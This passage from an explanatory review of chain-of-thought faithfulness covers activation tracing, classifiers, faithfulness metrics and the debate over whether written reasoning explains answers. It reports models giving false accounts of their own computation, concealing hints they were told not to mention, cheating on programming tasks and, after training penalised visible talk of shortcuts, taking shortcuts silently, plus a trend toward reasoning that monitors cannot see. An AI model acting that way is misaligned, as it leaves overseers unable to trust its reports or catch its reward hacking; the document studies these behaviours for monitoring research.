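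### Reading and altering internal states

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for computation that its written steps don't show. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with more exact calculations, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits. In another case, they gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8.

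This kind of tracing gives the most direct evidence available, but it takes a lot of work for a single case. Training a simple classifier takes less. Ye and colleagues trained one to read from Gemma's activations how many brackets were still open at each step of a bracket-matching problem. It was right 82% of the time, although Gemma got none of the answers right. The model had the information but didn't use it correctly in its answer, much as a poor head can produce a wrong decision from correct concepts.

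Jia and Mu's classifier recognised silent bypasses with 79.4% accuracy, about 12 points better than always choosing the most common outcome. This doesn't establish that the model uses the information the classifier detects, so they also tried altering the activations. Pushing Gemma's activations along one direction associated with following errors didn't reliably change its behaviour at any strength. Pushing along eight directions at once stopped it from following the error in 14 of 57 cases.

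The states may still have played a role despite the failure. A model may spread the relevant calculation over many activations, and adding the same change throughout its writing is a crude way to interfere with that calculation.

### Judging a single chain

A user with one wrong answer needs to know whether the chain that came with it is faithful, which an average over thousands of problems can't show. Shen and colleagues tested how well eleven methods judge the faithfulness of individual chains, using the labels their two experts had given each chain. The table averages the published F1 scores of six methods over four models and four datasets, weighting each combination equally.

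| Method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 32 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Cutting the chain short | 41 |
| Inserting an error | 45 |
| Language model judges each step | 55 |
| Language model judges the whole chain | 62 |

Inserting an error worked best for two models on algebra problems, with scores of 59 and 67, probably because each calculation depends on the one before. It did worse on most other combinations of model and task. Shen and colleagues explain that the steps in a chain about facts or biology are often loosely connected, so an error in one step may not change the answer, for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

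However, the ranking favours the language-model judges because they can look for the same signs in the text as the experts did, such as skipped steps, contradictions and reasons that seemed to come after the decision. If a model ignores a perfectly written chain, nothing in the text shows this. The experts would label the chain faithful, and an error-insertion test would score lower for detecting that the model ignored it. The scores therefore measure agreement with a careful reader, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as a measure of faithfulness.

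Even this agreement was lower for the more capable models. The whole-chain judge averaged 74 on chains from Llama-3.1-8B but 47 on those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that better models write more convincing chains, which makes the unfaithful ones harder to spot.

### Dependence that the chain doesn't express

Liu and colleagues compare the earlier steps an answer needs according to the text with the earlier steps that actually affect the model's prediction, rather than asking whether the chain looks faithful. In the pen problem, the answer 14 needs only the last step, "28 / 2 = 14". If other steps still affect the model's prediction after it has seen that one, the chain doesn't express that dependence.

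A language model first reads the chain and marks the smallest set of earlier steps that supports each later step and the answer. Let q be the question, Y the answer, S the steps that support it and R the remaining steps. Then

- supported dependence: D₂ = I(Y;S|q)
- unsupported dependence: D₁ = I(Y;R|q,S)
- answer unfaithfulness = D₁/(D₁ + D₂).

These are the conditional information measures used earlier for concepts. For a single chain, Liu and colleagues calculate how far the model's probabilities shift as it sees more of the chain. (They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) Suppose 14 and 28 are the only possible answers to the pen problem, with these probabilities:

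| What the model sees | Probability of 14 |
|---|---|
| The question | 50% |
| The question and the last step | 90% |
| The question and all three steps | 95% |

The shift is 0.53 bits from the first row to the second and 0.02 bits from the second to the third. The answer's unfaithfulness is 0.02/(0.53 + 0.02), or about 4%. A score for the whole chain uses the same ratio, with each kind of dependence first summed over every step and the answer.

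To check the measure, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, presented as an expert's opinion, and told it not to mention this. Answer unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2, while the score for the whole chain barely changed. When they gave the model a secret outline of the solution instead, the whole-chain score rose, from 26.0% to 32.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. The score that rose thus roughly matched the kind of hidden help the model received.

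The unfaithfulness score doesn't count information that goes straight from the question to the answer, because every term in D₁ and D₂ is conditional on the question. This matters for wrong answers because a model whose answer barely depends on its written steps could still get a low score, as long as that small dependence is on the supporting steps.

### Unfaithful chains and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues used this measure to test whether wrong answers come with less faithful chains. They compared scores using Cliff's δ, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has the higher score minus the chance that a randomly chosen right answer does. A δ of 0 means the score does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The table converts their results for Qwen3-30B into the chance that the wrong answer has the higher score, (δ + 1)/2, so 50% is no better than guessing.

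| Dataset | Unfaithfulness of the answer | Unfaithfulness of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 44% | 59% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 44% | 57% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 63% | 41% |

Whether right or wrong answers score as more faithful depends on the dataset and on which of the two scores is used. On the mathematics problems, wrong answers were slightly more faithful to their supporting steps than right ones, but their chains as a whole were slightly less faithful. The smaller models that Liu and colleagues tested didn't show a consistent pattern either.

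The pen chains show how this can happen. If the model's answer of 28 in the chain with the omitted step depends only on "36 − 8 = 28", the answer is faithful to the chain but wrong. A model might also write all three steps and answer 14 without using the last one, because it recognises the problem. In that case, the chain doesn't explain the correct answer.

Whether an answer is right is therefore poor evidence of whether the chain is faithful. Developers also cannot expect to improve one property by training for the other. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on its own correct solutions, its accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, but the unfaithfulness of its chains rose too, from 17.3% to 19.8%. When the training also rewarded faithfulness and removed idle steps, unfaithfulness was 18.3% and accuracy was 78.8%.

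The connection appears stronger in Shen and colleagues' data. Their experts judged 52% of the chains with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. In the units of the table above, these rates correspond to 64%, close to Liu and colleagues' highest value. The skipped steps and contradictions that the experts looked for also cause wrong answers. Pooling the datasets may strengthen the link further, because difficult questions can produce both more mistakes and more gaps in the reasoning. Whether unfaithfulness predicts mistakes therefore depends partly on whether its definition includes bad reasoning.

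Unfaithfulness was more clearly related to uncertainty. Across all the models and datasets Liu and colleagues tested, models tended to be less sure of answers with more unsupported dependence, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 for answer unfaithfulness. The measure itself may produce some of this correlation, because when the supporting steps make a model almost certain of its answer, the other steps can do little to change the prediction.

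These results are limited because the whole calculation relies on a language model to decide which steps support which, and the largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. The two can also still be related in some cases, even without a consistent association, since an unreported hint can cause a wrong answer.

### Whether a chain is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone doesn't adequately explain a model's answer. For a chain to be faithful, they require that each step matter to the result, that the answer depend on the reasoning and that the chain include every critical influence. Sound logic is desirable, but a faithful chain can lack it because the model may reason badly.

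Their main reason for doubt is that a language model processes many relations between words and numbers in parallel, and several routes may lead to the same answer. A chain of thought presents a single route in sequence, so it may describe a real part of the process and still omit other parts that affected the answer. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 217 used methods or safety arguments that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

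Other researchers reply that chains are informative when a task can't be done without them. If a model can't hold all the intermediate results internally, it has to write them down and read them back, so the text is part of the computation that produces the answer. Harmful plans that take many steps would also have to appear in writing, at least in part, so a monitor could catch them. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that chains revealed models cheating on real programming tasks.

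Writing out the steps made GPT-4o far more accurate on the logic problems of Rao and colleagues, which fits this view. But a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that the content of the steps matters. Barez and colleagues point to experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also helped models solve problems, apparently by giving them more computation before the answer. The error-insertion test is better evidence that the content matters, because extra computation alone wouldn't explain why Gemma usually followed a false number in multistep arithmetic.

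But a chain that the model needs can still be incomplete. A model may need to write 36, 28 and 14 to solve the pen problem, yet copy the 28 from a hint without mentioning the hint. Shen and colleagues also found more unfaithful chains on hard logic problems (38%) than on easy ones (18%), mostly because of skipped steps and contradictions. This is compatible with Jia and Mu's finding that written steps have more influence on hard tasks, because a step can strongly affect the answer even when the chain leaves out the next one.

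The two sides' slogans exaggerate their disagreement. Barez and colleagues accept that chains may be part of the computation in difficult tasks and that an unfaithful chain can be useful. They recommend testing faithfulness task by task. The two sides still disagree about how much to trust an untested chain.

Barez and colleagues defend faithfulness as a standard for machines, even though people also invent reasons for their decisions. They argue that experts in critical fields have to support their reasons with documents and other evidence, while users often accept a model's written steps without checking them. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations in a way that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts, and training can teach a model to keep its real reasons out of the text.

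Google observed something like this in a small training run that accidentally penalised written reasoning about shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) warns of a related trend, in which models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

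The second trend weakens the reply to Barez and colleagues but doesn't refute it. A model needs a written chain of thought only for tasks it can't do without one, and newer models can do harder tasks without one. The arithmetic for which a nine-billion-parameter model needed written steps may be easy for a current model without them, so researchers would have to repeat the tests on each new model to find the tasks for which its chains still matter.
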